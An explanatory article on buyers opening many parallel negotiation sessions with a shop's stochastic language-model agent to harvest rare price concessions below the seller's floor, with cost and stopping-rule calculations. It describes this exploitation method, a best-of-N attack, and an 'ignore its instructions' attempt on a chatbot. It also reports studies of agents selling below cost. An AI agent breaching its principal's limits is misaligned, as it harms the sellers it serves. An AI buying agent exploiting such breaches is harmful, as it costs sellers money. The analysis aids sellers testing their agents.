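# Resampling many parallel negotiation sessions to catch a stochastic agent's one concession

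## What it means to resample a negotiating agent

Some online shops use software to bargain with customers over prices and refunds. The software often runs on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and may offer the same customer different prices for the same item on different occasions. A buyer can take advantage of this by resampling, which means negotiating with the same software for the same item many times, starting afresh each time, and accepting only the lowest price offered.

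Suppose a shop lists an item at $100 and has an agent bargain with buyers, instructing it never to sell below $80. In 99 negotiations out of 100, the agent settles on a price between $85 and $95, with every price in that range equally likely. In the remaining one, it breaks the instruction and agrees to $60.

A person who haggles once can expect to pay about $90. A buyer's software can instead open many fresh conversations with the agent, one after another or all at once. In each, it makes a low offer, bargains until the agent names a price at which it will sell, and records that price without paying. Suppose ten conversations end at $91, $87, $94, $89, $86, $92, $88, $93, $90 and $87. The software returns to the one that ended at $86, accepts, pays, and lets the other nine lapse. If the eighth had ended at $60 instead of $93, the software would have taken that price, and the shop would have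 sold the item for $20 less than the lowest price it allows.

This takes no bargaining skill. The software can send the same messages in every conversation because the gain comes from reading the prices and rejecting most of them.

### Agents, sessions, floors and concessions

A language model computes how probable each word is to come next in a text. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pick usually involves chance, so a word with a probability of 30% comes up about three times in ten. Sampling a reply means generating it this way, and the same question can therefore get different answers. In a negotiation the differences can grow. If the agent's first counter-offer happens to be $88 in one conversation and $94 in another, the rest of each conversation builds on a different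 number.

Sataua (2026) explains in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that an agent runs on the same kind of model as a chatbot, but in a loop, so it can take further steps while its user is not looking instead of waiting after each answer. A shop's agent might check the stock, make a counter-offer and record a sale. Agents already bargain over real goods. Meta's agent Muse struck a deal for a Toronto man's keyboard on Facebook Marketplace without his knowledge, and in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) agents for 69 employees agreed on 186 sales of their belongings. The sums are still small. According to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same shopping days a year earlier.

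A session is one negotiation with the agent, from the first message until the two sides reach a deal or one gives up. The agent begins each session with no memory of the others. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated such sessions between buyer and seller agents haggling over real products. The buyer agent opens by expressing interest and making a first offer, and the two then take turns. After each round, another model classifies the buyer's reply as an acceptance, a rejection or a wish to continue. A session that reaches 30 rounds without agreement counts as a rejection.

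The floor is the lowest price the seller has told its agent to accept, here $80. The counterparty, the customer or software negotiating with the agent, does not know the floor. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) treats such hidden limits, the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, as a central challenge of any negotiation. In the worked example, the floor appears only in the agent's instructions, and nothing outside the model blocks a lower price.

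A concession is any outcome that gives the counterparty better terms than the agent usually does. A price of $86 is a small concession and $60 is a large one. A refund after the return period would also count. A concession below the floor is a floor breach.

The 1% chance of a breach is an assumption, but measured rates lie on both sides of it. Zhu and colleagues told their seller agents to reject any deal below the wholesale cost. Across nine models, the rate of below-cost deals ran from 0.31% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 7.91% for Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1's rate was 0.71%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well follow their instructions more reliably. The experiment was also difficult for sellers, since in one session out of five the buyer's budget was 20% below the seller's cost. Most sellers broke the limit more often in those sessions, and o4-mini broke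 it only there. But a buyer seeking a breach would presumably push about as hard, so those sessions may be the better guide. The rates measure how often sellers went below cost but not by how much, so the $60 is only an illustration.

### Four conditions

Resampling pays only where four things are true.

1. Outcomes vary from session to session. The variation has to be in the terms and not just in the wording. An agent that phrases its refusals in a hundred ways but always ends at $90 gives the buyer nothing to choose from.

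2. The seller does not connect the sessions. Each has to pass for a new customer, because an agent that knew it had already offered this buyer $87 and $91 could simply repeat itself, or stop. The agent's own lack of memory is not quite enough for this, since the shop may keep records that the agent never sees. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* deals with the reverse arrangement, in which one seller bargains with many independent buyers over separate, sealed channels. There the seller has the overview and uses it to look for the buyer who will pay the most. With resampling the buyer has the overview, and what looks to the shop like ten customers is one.

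3. A session costs little compared with what another try might save. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, who model software that negotiates with many sellers at once, list tokens, time and the sellers' attention among the things that each extra negotiation uses up. In the worked example, ten sessions brought the price down from about $90 to $86. At a dollar a session the buyer would have spent $10 to save $4. At a cent a session the same search costs ten cents.

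4. The buyer can still accept an offer after comparing it with others. If each price lapses as soon as the conversation pauses, the buyer has to decide on $86 before knowing whether the next session will bring $85 or $94.

The fourth condition matters less for floor breaches than for ordinary discounts. A buyer who has seen a few prices around $90 can accept $60 without further comparison, and software can follow a rule such as "take anything under $80 at once". When the buyer is searching among ordinary prices, an offer that stays open is very useful, and software is well suited to keeping one open. *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that The RealReal, a marketplace for secondhand luxury goods, holds an item for 20 minutes when a user adds it to the cart. Reporters from The Verge had Muse agents keep items on hold for hours, during which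 other shoppers could not buy them. These holds applied to items in a cart, not to negotiated prices, but a buyer could use a hold in the same way to keep one offer open while collecting others.

The buyer needs to avoid accepting too early, because software that accepted every good price might end up owing money for several identical items. Xu and Zhu model this risk as a penalty for each acceptance beyond the first. The penalty represents the work of cancelling, the harm to sellers, the damage to the buyer's reputation, or a tentative acceptance that turns out to be legally binding. A buyer who resamples is therefore in the best position when the agent holds to its price and the buyer has promised nothing.

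### Longer arguments and other sellers

A buyer can also try to get a better price by staying in one session and arguing. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that this worked on a shopkeeping agent in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory. Every message stays in the conversation, so a good argument, a false claim or persistence can make a concession more likely. Resampling adds sessions without changing the chance of a concession in each one. An opening that makes the agent less likely to concede therefore affects only one session.

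A buyer can also combine the two by finding a script that works fairly often and running it many times. People who try to get forbidden answers out of chatbots have the same options. Some resend a request with small changes until one attempt succeeds, which researchers call a best-of-N attack.

Getting quotes from several shops looks more like resampling than arguing does, since it also involves many negotiations and one purchase. Xu and Zhu model a version of this. A platform has accepted a customer's order and must buy the item before a delivery deadline. It launches several negotiating agents at once, each facing a different seller and all with the same maximum price, and keeps at most one of the resulting deals. The sellers have different minimum prices, so a low price shows that a particular seller is willing to sell for less, perhaps because its costs are lower. Sellers who lose the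 order lose it to a competitor.

In the worked example there is no competitor. The shop's costs and floor are the same in all ten sessions, so the gap between $86 and $94 reflects only how the conversations went, not anything about the item or the shop. The number of sellers also limits comparison shopping. Xu and Zhu's platform can open no more negotiations than there are eligible sellers, whereas a buyer can open as many sessions with one agent as cost and the seller's attention permit.

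One of their results does seem to apply to resampling. They prove, under some assumptions about how sellers' minimum prices are distributed, that a buyer with more negotiations running should offer less in each, because it no longer depends on any single one to succeed. A buyer who resamples can similarly make offers that would be foolish in a single negotiation, since it loses almost nothing if a session collapses.

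### Bargain hunting and floor breaches

When the software in the example buys at $86, the shop gets a price within the limits it set, although it may have hoped to give that discount only to customers who would otherwise have walked away, a plan that resampling undermines. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes an ordinary case of this kind in *To get a discount from this mattress company* (2024). The British company Eve Sleep let customers bargain with a chatbot named Nibble over a mattress priced at £940. A software engineer, George McGowan, first told the bot to ignore its instructions and sell for £500. It refused, and he ended up paying £870. Others then tried their own tricks, but none worked, according to Nibble's cofounder, so they compared discounts instead, and one had got down to £862. McGowan expected people to start sharing guides to getting the best price.

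As a group, those shoppers were doing by hand something close to what the buyer's software does alone. They had many sessions with one agent, got prices that differed by a few pounds, and could all see which was lowest.

A purchase at $60 is different, because the shop never agreed to sell to anyone at that price. The agent offers it only when it occasionally fails, and a buyer who opens sessions until that happens is harvesting floor breaches. A breach can be hard for the buyer to recognize, because the buyer does not know the floor and a price of $79, which is a breach, looks much like $81, which is not. The worked example leaves a wide gap between $85 and $60, so a buyer who has seen a handful of ordinary prices is unlikely to mistake $60 for one of them.

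A customer who is refused a refund may come back when another clerk is at the counter, and a caller who dislikes an answer may hang up and try another representative. Shops have tolerated this because few customers ask more than two or three times. Asking again is slow and a little embarrassing, and there are only so many clerks, some of whom remember faces. So a mistake that clerks make once in a hundred conversations costs a shop very little, since any one customer is unlikely to encounter it, let alone on purpose. Software that opens several hundred negotiation sessions in an afternoon can search for such a mistake deliberately.

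## Why the same agent gives different terms in different sessions

An agent's terms differ from one session to the next for several reasons, and the seller controls only some of them.

### Random choice of words

Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The formula includes a setting called the temperature. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

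pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a case with only four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

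Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 roughly halves the top token's probability but makes the bottom token about a hundred times likelier (its probability at 0.5 is 0.08% before rounding). So an agent that breaches its floor only when it samples an unlikely word could breach it far more often at a higher temperature, while its usual prices hardly change.

The seller, or the firm that supplies the agent, sets the temperature. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) describe 1.0 as the default and as common in commercial use.

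Many programs also discard the least likely tokens before drawing one. They may keep only the 50 most probable, for instance, or the smallest group whose probabilities add up to 95%. This filter can remove a token with a 1% probability, but a breach can also result from several likelier choices in a row. Three successive choices with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 25% occur together 1% of the time, and the filter would normally keep all three.

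The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. A shop that had recorded the seed and everything the model read could in principle replay the session that ended at $60. Hydari and Iqbal add that the replay works only if the underlying calculation also gives the same result, which it may not on a busy server.

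### What remains at temperature zero

A seller could set the temperature to zero, which in practice makes the program always pick the token with the highest score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) reports that identical messages often still lead to different sessions, because the same prompt can give different tokens depending on whether the server handles it alone or together with other prompts.

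Rounding is part of the cause. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the same happens with the other 0.4. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Rounding alone does not explain the variation, because, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out, a chip that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. But servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes the post's conclusion that the load on the server, and therefore the batch size, varies unpredictably, so a customer's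 reply can depend on how many other people are using the same server.

The lab also released routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, and used them to run a small model, Qwen3-8B, with identical results each time. A seller that runs its own model could do the same, but one that rents a model from a large provider usually can't control this.

These numerical differences are tiny, and at temperature zero they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. But once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports tests in which two older models received the same prompts repeatedly at temperature zero. The number of distinct replies was about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and about 9% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the wording stayed the same, and replies with different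 wording can still offer the same price, so the share of sessions with different terms would presumably be lower.

Server load also seems unlikely to cause many floor breaches. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that such numerical noise shifts token probabilities significantly when they are between 20% and 80%, but negligibly when they are close to 0% or 100%. Server load could therefore change the outcome of a near-tie between $88 and $89, but a token with a 1% chance keeps roughly a 1% chance.

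At temperature zero the program would never pick that 1% token, which would prevent rare breaches like this one. But if some other opening message makes $60 the agent's top choice, the agent will sell at $60 almost every time a buyer sends that message.

### How small differences grow

In an ordinary chat, a different token may only change the phrasing, but it can have larger effects when the model acts. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with a customer-support agent. When asked about a disputed refund, the agent writes a short command that either looks up the order or passes the case to a human. The two commands differ by a few tokens, but the program carries out whichever one the agent writes, and the next message builds on the result. Current models also tend to reason at length before they answer, and each token of that reasoning is another random draw.

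One of the transcripts in Anthropic's *Project Deal* shows how an opening price can affect the final price. The seller's agent asked $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65, which the buyer's agent accepted. If the seller's agent had opened at $67 and the rest had gone the same way, the bike would have sold for $61, so an $8 difference in the opening price would have led to a $4 difference in the sale price.

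In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the opening number. They had pairs of agents bargain over goods from Craigslist listings, and told some sellers to start above their target price. They scored each sale on a scale where 0 is the seller's lowest acceptable price and 1 is its target. With GPT-4o on both sides, the instruction raised the seller's average score from 0.61 to 0.98. Warning the buyer about the tactic lowered it only to 0.92. Reasoning models were less susceptible, so the effect may well be weaker in today's agents. But an agent that happens to open high without being told to probably gets some of the same benefit, and it may open low in another session.

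### What the buyer can change

A buyer normally has no access to the temperature or the seed, and cannot see who else is using the server. But it writes its own messages, and rewording them is the simplest way to get varied replies from an agent that runs at temperature zero. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, small changes to the prompt raised the proportion of distinct replies from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o mini and from 9% to 27% for Llama. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every reply was different even without rewording, so a buyer can send the same script again to most agents.

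The new wording need not be more persuasive. In *Project Deal*, some people told their agents to bargain aggressively, and as buyers those agents paid no less than the others. The agents' beliefs about each side's situation seem to matter more. Liang and Xu told both agents how much delay would hurt the buyer and the seller. The buyer got 40% of the total gain from the deal on average when delay hurt the buyer more, and 71% when it hurt the seller more. A customer can claim to be in no hurry, but a shop's agent has less reason to believe that claim than the agents in the experiment had to believe their instructions.

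The model's input also includes text that the buyer never sees. Before each reply, the agent's program may add the stock level, the buyer's past orders or the current refund policy. Two requests that look identical to the buyer can therefore reach the model with different text. If there are 40 units in stock on Monday and two on Friday, the agent might quote different prices even with no randomness. The model's supplier may also have updated it between sessions.

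A buyer can influence some of this hidden context without being able to read it, for example by opening a new account or coming back at another time of day. It may then get a lower price because of the shop's pricing policy rather than chance. If new customers get $87 and regular customers $94, opening a new account gets the buyer the lower price, but further sessions won't lower it again for that reason. The buyer can't tell from the lower price alone whether policy or chance produced it. To find out, it would have to repeat sessions with the account, timing and wording held fixed.

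### How much the price of one item varies

All this shows that terms can differ, but not by how much. *Project Deal* comes closest to a repeated sale of real goods. Anthropic ran the market in four parallel runs with the same 69 employees, belongings and instructions, although only one run led to actual exchanges. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the four runs, 161 items sold at least twice.

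Some of the price differences were large, but they do not measure how much one agent varies, because the seller's model changed between sales. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller, although the owner and the buyer were the same people both times. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 and $35 respectively.

Chance may still account for a good deal of the price gaps for the bike and the ruby. On average, an Opus seller got only $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, or about 13% of the average price of roughly $20. At that rate, the gap on a $65 bike would be around $9, but it was $27. Anthropic offered the bike and the ruby as illustrations and presumably picked striking ones. The number of interested buyers also affected the ruby's price. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk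 it down.

Runs A and D would make a better comparison because they used one model throughout. Anthropic's main report does not compare their prices, and the blogger dgallitelli writes that the company has not released the data. Even those prices could differ for several reasons. For example, the software called on agents in random order, so the same ruby could attract three bidders in one run and one in the other. A shop's customer who opens a fresh session faces no rival bidders, so prices might vary less.

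### Why a steady average says little about one price

A different kind of evidence seems to suggest that the spread is small. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated negotiations over products, meals, taxi rides and apartments. Each model went through the full set three times with different seeds. GPT-5.4 averaged 35.4 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 1.2 between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 42.1, with a standard deviation of 0.9. On a subset of 32 tasks, Gemini averaged 42.4 at temperature 0, 42.6 at 0.7 and 41.9 at 1.0.

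These are averages over many items, and averaging hides most of what a resampling buyer is looking for. Suppose a benchmark has 160 items that all behave like the one in the worked example, and an agent sells each of them once. The average price will be about $89.70, and it will vary by only about 33 cents from one full run to the next because high and low prices largely cancel out. A single item, though, may sell for anywhere from $60 to $95. If the agent breaches its floor on one item, that item's price falls by about $30, but the average over all 160 falls by only 19 cents.

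If the 160 results vary independently, the standard deviation of a single result is about √160, or 12.6, times that of the average. GPT-5.4's standard deviation of 1.2 points for the average would then correspond to about 15 points on a typical task, which is a lot for a model that averages 35. Three runs are too few to estimate this precisely, but they are consistent with wide variation on each task.

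The temperature result needs the same caution. In the worked example, raising the chance of a breach from 0.1% to 1% would lower the average price by 27 cents. Hardly anyone would notice that drop in a benchmark score, but the higher chance would matter a great deal to a buyer hunting for breaches. AgenticPay's main score is also a poor guide to price, because it rewards quick deals in which both sides gain and is the same whether the buyer or the seller gets the larger share of a given gain.

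Takenami and colleagues report large standard deviations, about 0.3 on their scale for GPT-4o, but attribute them to the variety of products. They simulated each product only twice per condition and gave the agents new personalities the second time.

### Repeating one negotiation

Measuring the spread of one item's price requires running the same negotiation many times with the same model, instructions and settings. Benchmarks have little need for this because they are designed to rank models over a range of tasks. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), for example, runs each model through each episode once, at temperature zero. A freight study, *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), includes ten repetitions per setting.

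The closest study is Liang and Xu's simulation, in which a supplier's agent and a buyer's agent bargain over a quantity and a payment, both with instructions to reject any deal that would lose them money. In the main experiment, nine models each played against a copy of themselves under 16 conditions, 15 times per condition, at a temperature of 1.0. The three models in the lowest tier, all from an earlier generation, made deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the three flagships, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, never did.

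Buyers lost money in most of the bad deals, because they had to estimate uncertain demand. Sellers only had to compare a price with a known cost, which is closer to respecting a price floor, but they still sold below cost in 29 deals (1.4%). Most of these seem to have come from one older model, Qwen2.5-14B, whose rate was 10%.

The flagships' clean record is encouraging for sellers, but each played only 240 negotiations. A model with a 1% chance of a bad deal per negotiation would make none in 240 about 9% of the time. When Liang and Xu paired flagships from different companies, 3 of 1,440 negotiations ended in money-losing deals, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. An agent that avoids bad deals with one kind of counterparty may therefore make them with another.

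Fifteen repetitions of a condition are far too few to show rare events reliably, since they would miss a breach with a 1% chance of occurring in each session 86% of the time. Liang and Xu also mainly report averages and failure rates, which don't show the 15 individual outcomes for each condition. The buyer's demand, who opened, the stated cost of delay and the model's tier together accounted for only 15% of the variation in how the agents split the gain. The other 85% includes chance, but also large differences between companies, whose models gave the buyer anywhere from 40% to 70% on average.

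In some negotiations, the terms vary little between sessions. In *LLM Rationalis* (2025), agents exchanged only numbers, and any price from $225,000 to $235,000 was acceptable to both sides. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini consistently closed at $225,000. A buyer would gain nothing by resampling there, since the first session already ends at the seller's minimum.

No study found so far runs one negotiation hundreds of times with fixed settings and publishes every price, so the even spread between $85 and $95 and the 1% chance of $60 are both assumptions. Prices below $85 might become gradually rarer, or an agent might hold firm in nearly every session and occasionally accept a far lower price, as in the worked example. A seller could check by running its own agent repeatedly against a scripted buyer. At a breach rate of 1%, a thousand sessions would produce about ten breaches, enough to distinguish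 1% from 3% but not from 0.7%.

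## What keeping the best of N sessions is worth to the buyer

Under the assumed prices, part of what a buyer gains by opening N sessions and keeping the lowest price comes from the spread of ordinary prices. The buyer exhausts that part of the gain within a few dozen sessions. The rest comes from floor breaches, which take more sessions to find but are worth far more.

### The chance of a breach and the lowest ordinary price

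Each session has a 99% chance of ending without a breach. If the sessions are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next, the chance that N sessions all end without a breach is 0.99 multiplied by itself N times. For any concession probability p,

chance of at least one concession in N sessions = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each session independently has a 1% chance of producing a concession, the buyer's chance of getting at least one is about 10% with 10 sessions, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. The chance reaches 50% at 69 sessions, and it takes 100 sessions on average to get the first concession.

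Now suppose that all N sessions end at ordinary prices. The N prices fall at random between $85 and $95 and cut that range into N + 1 gaps, which are equally long on average. The lowest price lies one gap above $85, so

expected lowest ordinary price = 85 + 10 / (N + 1)

This gives $90 for one session, $86 for nine and $85.10 for 99. The economist George Stigler used the same result, for prices spread evenly between 0 and 1, in *The Economics of Information* (1961), the paper that founded the theory of search. He asked how many sellers a buyer should visit when prices for the same thing differ. His examples included 27 Chicago dealers who quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for identical Chevrolets.

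In the worked example, with probability 0.99^N there is no breach and the buyer pays the lowest ordinary price. Otherwise it pays $60.

expected lowest price = 60 + 0.99^N × (25 + 10 / (N + 1))

| Sessions | Chance of a breach | Lowest price if no breach occurs | Lowest price overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $90.00 | $89.70 |
| 10 | 10% | $85.91 | $83.43 |
| 30 | 26% | $85.32 | $78.73 |
| 100 | 63% | $85.10 | $69.19 |
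| 300 | 95% | $85.03 | $61.23 |

When every session ends at an ordinary price, the second session saves the buyer $1.67 on average, the tenth 9 cents and the hundredth a tenth of a cent. Ordinary prices never fall below $85, however many sessions the buyer runs. If a breach were impossible, the buyer would therefore gain almost nothing after the first 30 sessions. In the worked example, where a breach is possible, the next 70 sessions lower the expected price by more than $9.

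### How the lower tail decides the gain

How long the buyer keeps benefiting from extra sessions depends on the lower tail of the price distribution, meaning how often very low prices occur and how low they go. The even spread between $85 and $95 has no such tail because no price falls below $85.

If ordinary prices instead followed a bell curve with the same average and the same standard deviation, about $2.89, the expected lowest of ten quotes would be $85.56, or 1.539 standard deviations below the average according to Stigler's table. The even spread gives $85.91, so a seller who looked at ten sessions could hardly tell the two apart. With more sessions, the bell curve's expected lowest price would fall to $82.76 for 100 sessions and $80.64 for 1,000, compared with $85.01 for 1,000 sessions under the even spread. About one session in 3,800 would end below the $80 floor. Buyers who run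 many sessions would therefore also gain from an agent whose prices thin out gradually, but more slowly than from one that occasionally drops to $60.

Once a buyer has a price in hand, the value of another session depends only on the prices below it, not on the average price or the overall spread. The expected gain is the chance of a better price multiplied by the average improvement when one occurs. In the worked example, a buyer holding an $85 price has a 1% chance of saving another $25, so the next session is worth 25 cents. A 5% chance of an $80 price would be worth the same.

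Making the seller's ordinary prices more uniform would therefore not discourage a buyer who is looking for a breach. If the agent's ordinary deals all fell between $89 and $91, shopping around for a better ordinary deal would save about a dollar at most. But a buyer whose best offer so far was $89 would have a 1% chance of saving $29 in another session, so that session would be worth 29 cents instead of 25.

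### When to stop

Stigler's buyer decides in advance how many quotes to get, choosing the number at which one more would cost as much as it is expected to save. Later economists studied a buyer who looks at each price before deciding whether to continue. McMillan and Rothschild (1994) survey this work in *Search* and show that the best policy is to set a reservation price and accept the first offer at or below it. At the reservation price, one more try would save, on average, exactly what it costs.

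In the worked example, a buyer with a price of x in hand, between $85 and $95, can expect another session to save

0.99 × (x − 85)² / 20 + 0.01 × (x − 60)

The first term covers ordinary prices. The chance that an ordinary price beats x is (x − 85) / 10, and the average improvement is then (x − 85) / 2. The second term covers the 1% chance of a breach at $60. When the best price so far is $90, another session is worth $1.54, mostly from the chance of a better ordinary price. Below about $87.35, the possible breach accounts for more than half of the value, and at $85 it accounts for all of it.

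The reservation price is the price at which the expected saving from another session equals the cost of that session. According to the textbook chapter *13.5 Search*, it also equals the buyer's expected total spending on the purchase and the search.

| Cost per session | Reservation price, and expected total spending | Average number of sessions | Chance that the buyer ends up with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
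| $0.01 | $61.00 | 100 | 100% |
| $0.20 | $80.00 | 100 | 100% |
| $0.30 | $85.91 | 10 | 10% |
| $1.00 | $88.79 | 2.6 | 2.6% |

The buyer's behaviour changes abruptly at a cost of 25 cents per session. Below that cost, the buyer rejects every ordinary price and continues until the agent breaches its floor. Just above it, the buyer accepts the first price near $85 and usually never sees a breach. The threshold falls with the breach rate. If the agent sold at $60 once in a thousand sessions instead of once in a hundred, the threshold would be 2.5 cents.

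McMillan and Rothschild point out that a buyer who follows the rule never goes back to an offer it has turned down, because a price that was too high before is still too high. So a buyer who knows how likely each price is and has unlimited time loses nothing if unaccepted offers lapse. Offers that stay open help when the buyer has a deadline, when the cost per session rises, or when the buyer is still learning what prices to expect.

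A buyer can use the same reasoning to choose where to search. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) extended the rule to sources with different odds. Each source has its own reservation price, and the buyer should start with the lowest. For example, a rival shop might have an agent that never breaches its floor but settles anywhere between $82 and $96. At a dollar per session, the rival's reservation price is $87.29, so a buyer would go there before trying the shop in the worked example. At a cent per session, the rival's is $82.53 and the first shop's is $61, so the buyer would start with the first shop, whose agent is unreliable, even though that shop's average price is 70 cents higher.

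### When the buyer does not know the odds

A real buyer would not know that one session in a hundred ends at $60. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) studies a similar problem in ordinary chatbot use, where a program generates several answers, scores them and keeps the best. Each answer takes compute to generate, and how good the answers can get is unknown in advance. The paper's method uses the scores so far to estimate the score at which to stop, sets that estimate high while there are few scores, and stops when the best score passes it. The method matched the quality of generating a fixed number of answers while generating 15% to 35% fewer on average.

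Their method must assume a general shape for the distribution of scores. They note that if the distribution could be anything, no stopping rule would do well in every case. For example, a buyer who has seen thirty prices between $85 and $95 can't tell from them whether the agent would breach its floor and sell at $60 once in a hundred sessions. A buyer who estimated the odds only from those prices would probably stop too early.

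Buyers can get around this by sharing what they find. Stigler describes pooling as a cheaper but less reliable form of search, since two buyers who compare notes have in effect visited each other's sellers. If one buyer posted about a $60 purchase, every later buyer who read it would know that it is worth continuing past $85. They would not know how often the agent makes that mistake, and a reader who assumed 1% when the true rate was one in a million could waste many sessions.

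### What a session costs

The 25-cent threshold is well above the cost of a session with a small model. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (Lee, 2026) reports the cost of negotiations between two language models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, over a software contract with five terms, including unit price and level of support. A negotiation in plain English averaged 17.6 turns and cost about three quarters of a cent ($0.00735) for both sides together. Both models are cheap, and they answered without reasoning first. Fewer than 1% of the negotiations ended in agreement, so the figure is essentially the cost of a negotiation that ends without a deal.

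Sessions cost more with stronger models. Suppose the buyer's software reads 20,000 tokens over a session, counting the conversation so far again at each turn, and writes 1,500. OpenAI has listed its smallest current model, GPT-6 Luna, at 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written, so the session costs about 0.3 cents. At the prices on OpenAI's *Flagship models* page, the same session costs 5.5 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol and 22 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. The prices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page are the same as Astra's.

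Even the most expensive of these models stays just below the threshold, but it would leave little profit. Running 100 sessions at 22 cents each costs $22 to save $25. With Luna, all 100 cost about 28 cents. Both companies also charge much less for rereading cached text, which lowers the cost of a long conversation. Resampling takes no skill, so a buyer has little reason to use a top model when a fixed script and a small model that reads the prices would be enough.

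The buyer may have costs besides tokens. If the shop required a new phone number for every session, and each number cost 30 cents, the cost per session would exceed the threshold whatever model the buyer used. The threshold is higher for more expensive items. If an agent sold a $10,000 item for $2,500 less than its best ordinary price in 1% of sessions, each further session would be worth $25, enough to pay a person to haggle.

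### One at a time or all at once

Opening sessions one at a time saves money because the buyer can stop as soon as it finds a breach. Suppose a session costs a cent. A buyer who must choose the number of sessions in advance does best with 321, which cost $3.21 and leave a 4% chance of finding no breach. The expected total is $64.20. A buyer who opens sessions one at a time needs 100 on average, and the expected total is $61.

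Opening all the sessions at once saves time. Burdett and Judd (1983), in *Equilibrium Price Dispersion*, give the example of a customer who can learn prices only by post. A reply takes a week, delivery takes another, and the customer needs the goods in two weeks, so the customer has to send all the letters on the first day, without waiting for replies. A buyer's software is in the same position if a sale ends in five minutes and a negotiation takes four.

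Most buyers would do better to run sessions in batches. According to Burdett and Judd, the best policy in general is to send a batch of letters, accept the lowest reply if it is below the reservation price, and otherwise send more. If a negotiation takes two minutes, 100 sessions run one after another take over three hours. With parallel batches of 50, the buyer needs about 2.5 batches on average, or 127 sessions, which take about five minutes. The extra 27 sessions cost 27 cents.

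*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) applies this idea to chatbot answers. Its method generates one batch of answers, then decides whether to generate a second based on the quality of the best answer so far and the time the first batch took. If the first batch was slow, perhaps because the server was busy, the method accepts a worse answer rather than wait again. In simulations, it matched the quality achieved by generating a fixed number of answers, while using less time and computation combined.

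A buyer might also want to hurry because the shop could correct its agent's instructions, run out of stock or notice a stream of similar conversations. Parallel sessions are likely to finish before any of this happens, though a sudden burst of them may be easier to notice.

### What changes with many sellers

Xu and Zhu work out the best number of parallel negotiations for a platform that buys from many sellers under a deadline. Their formula contains the same expression as the chance of a breach. If the platform launches m negotiators and each has a chance q of getting its seller to accept, the chance of at least one acceptance is S = 1 − (1 − q)^m. The platform's expected profit is

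(V + L + δ − C(q)) × S − L − κm − δmq

Here V is the value of filling the customer's order, L is the loss from failing to fill it, κ is the cost of each negotiator, and δ is the cost of each acceptance beyond the one the platform needs. C(q) is the price cap, the most that a negotiator may pay, and it rises with q because more sellers accept a higher price. (δ appears twice because the formula first charges for every acceptance and then refunds the one the platform keeps.)

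If the cap stays the same, each extra negotiator adds less than the one before, because it helps only when all the others have failed, and the chance of that shrinks by the same proportion with each negotiator added. A platform should therefore stop adding negotiators at some point, even when it could contact more sellers, unless extra negotiators and extra acceptances cost nothing.

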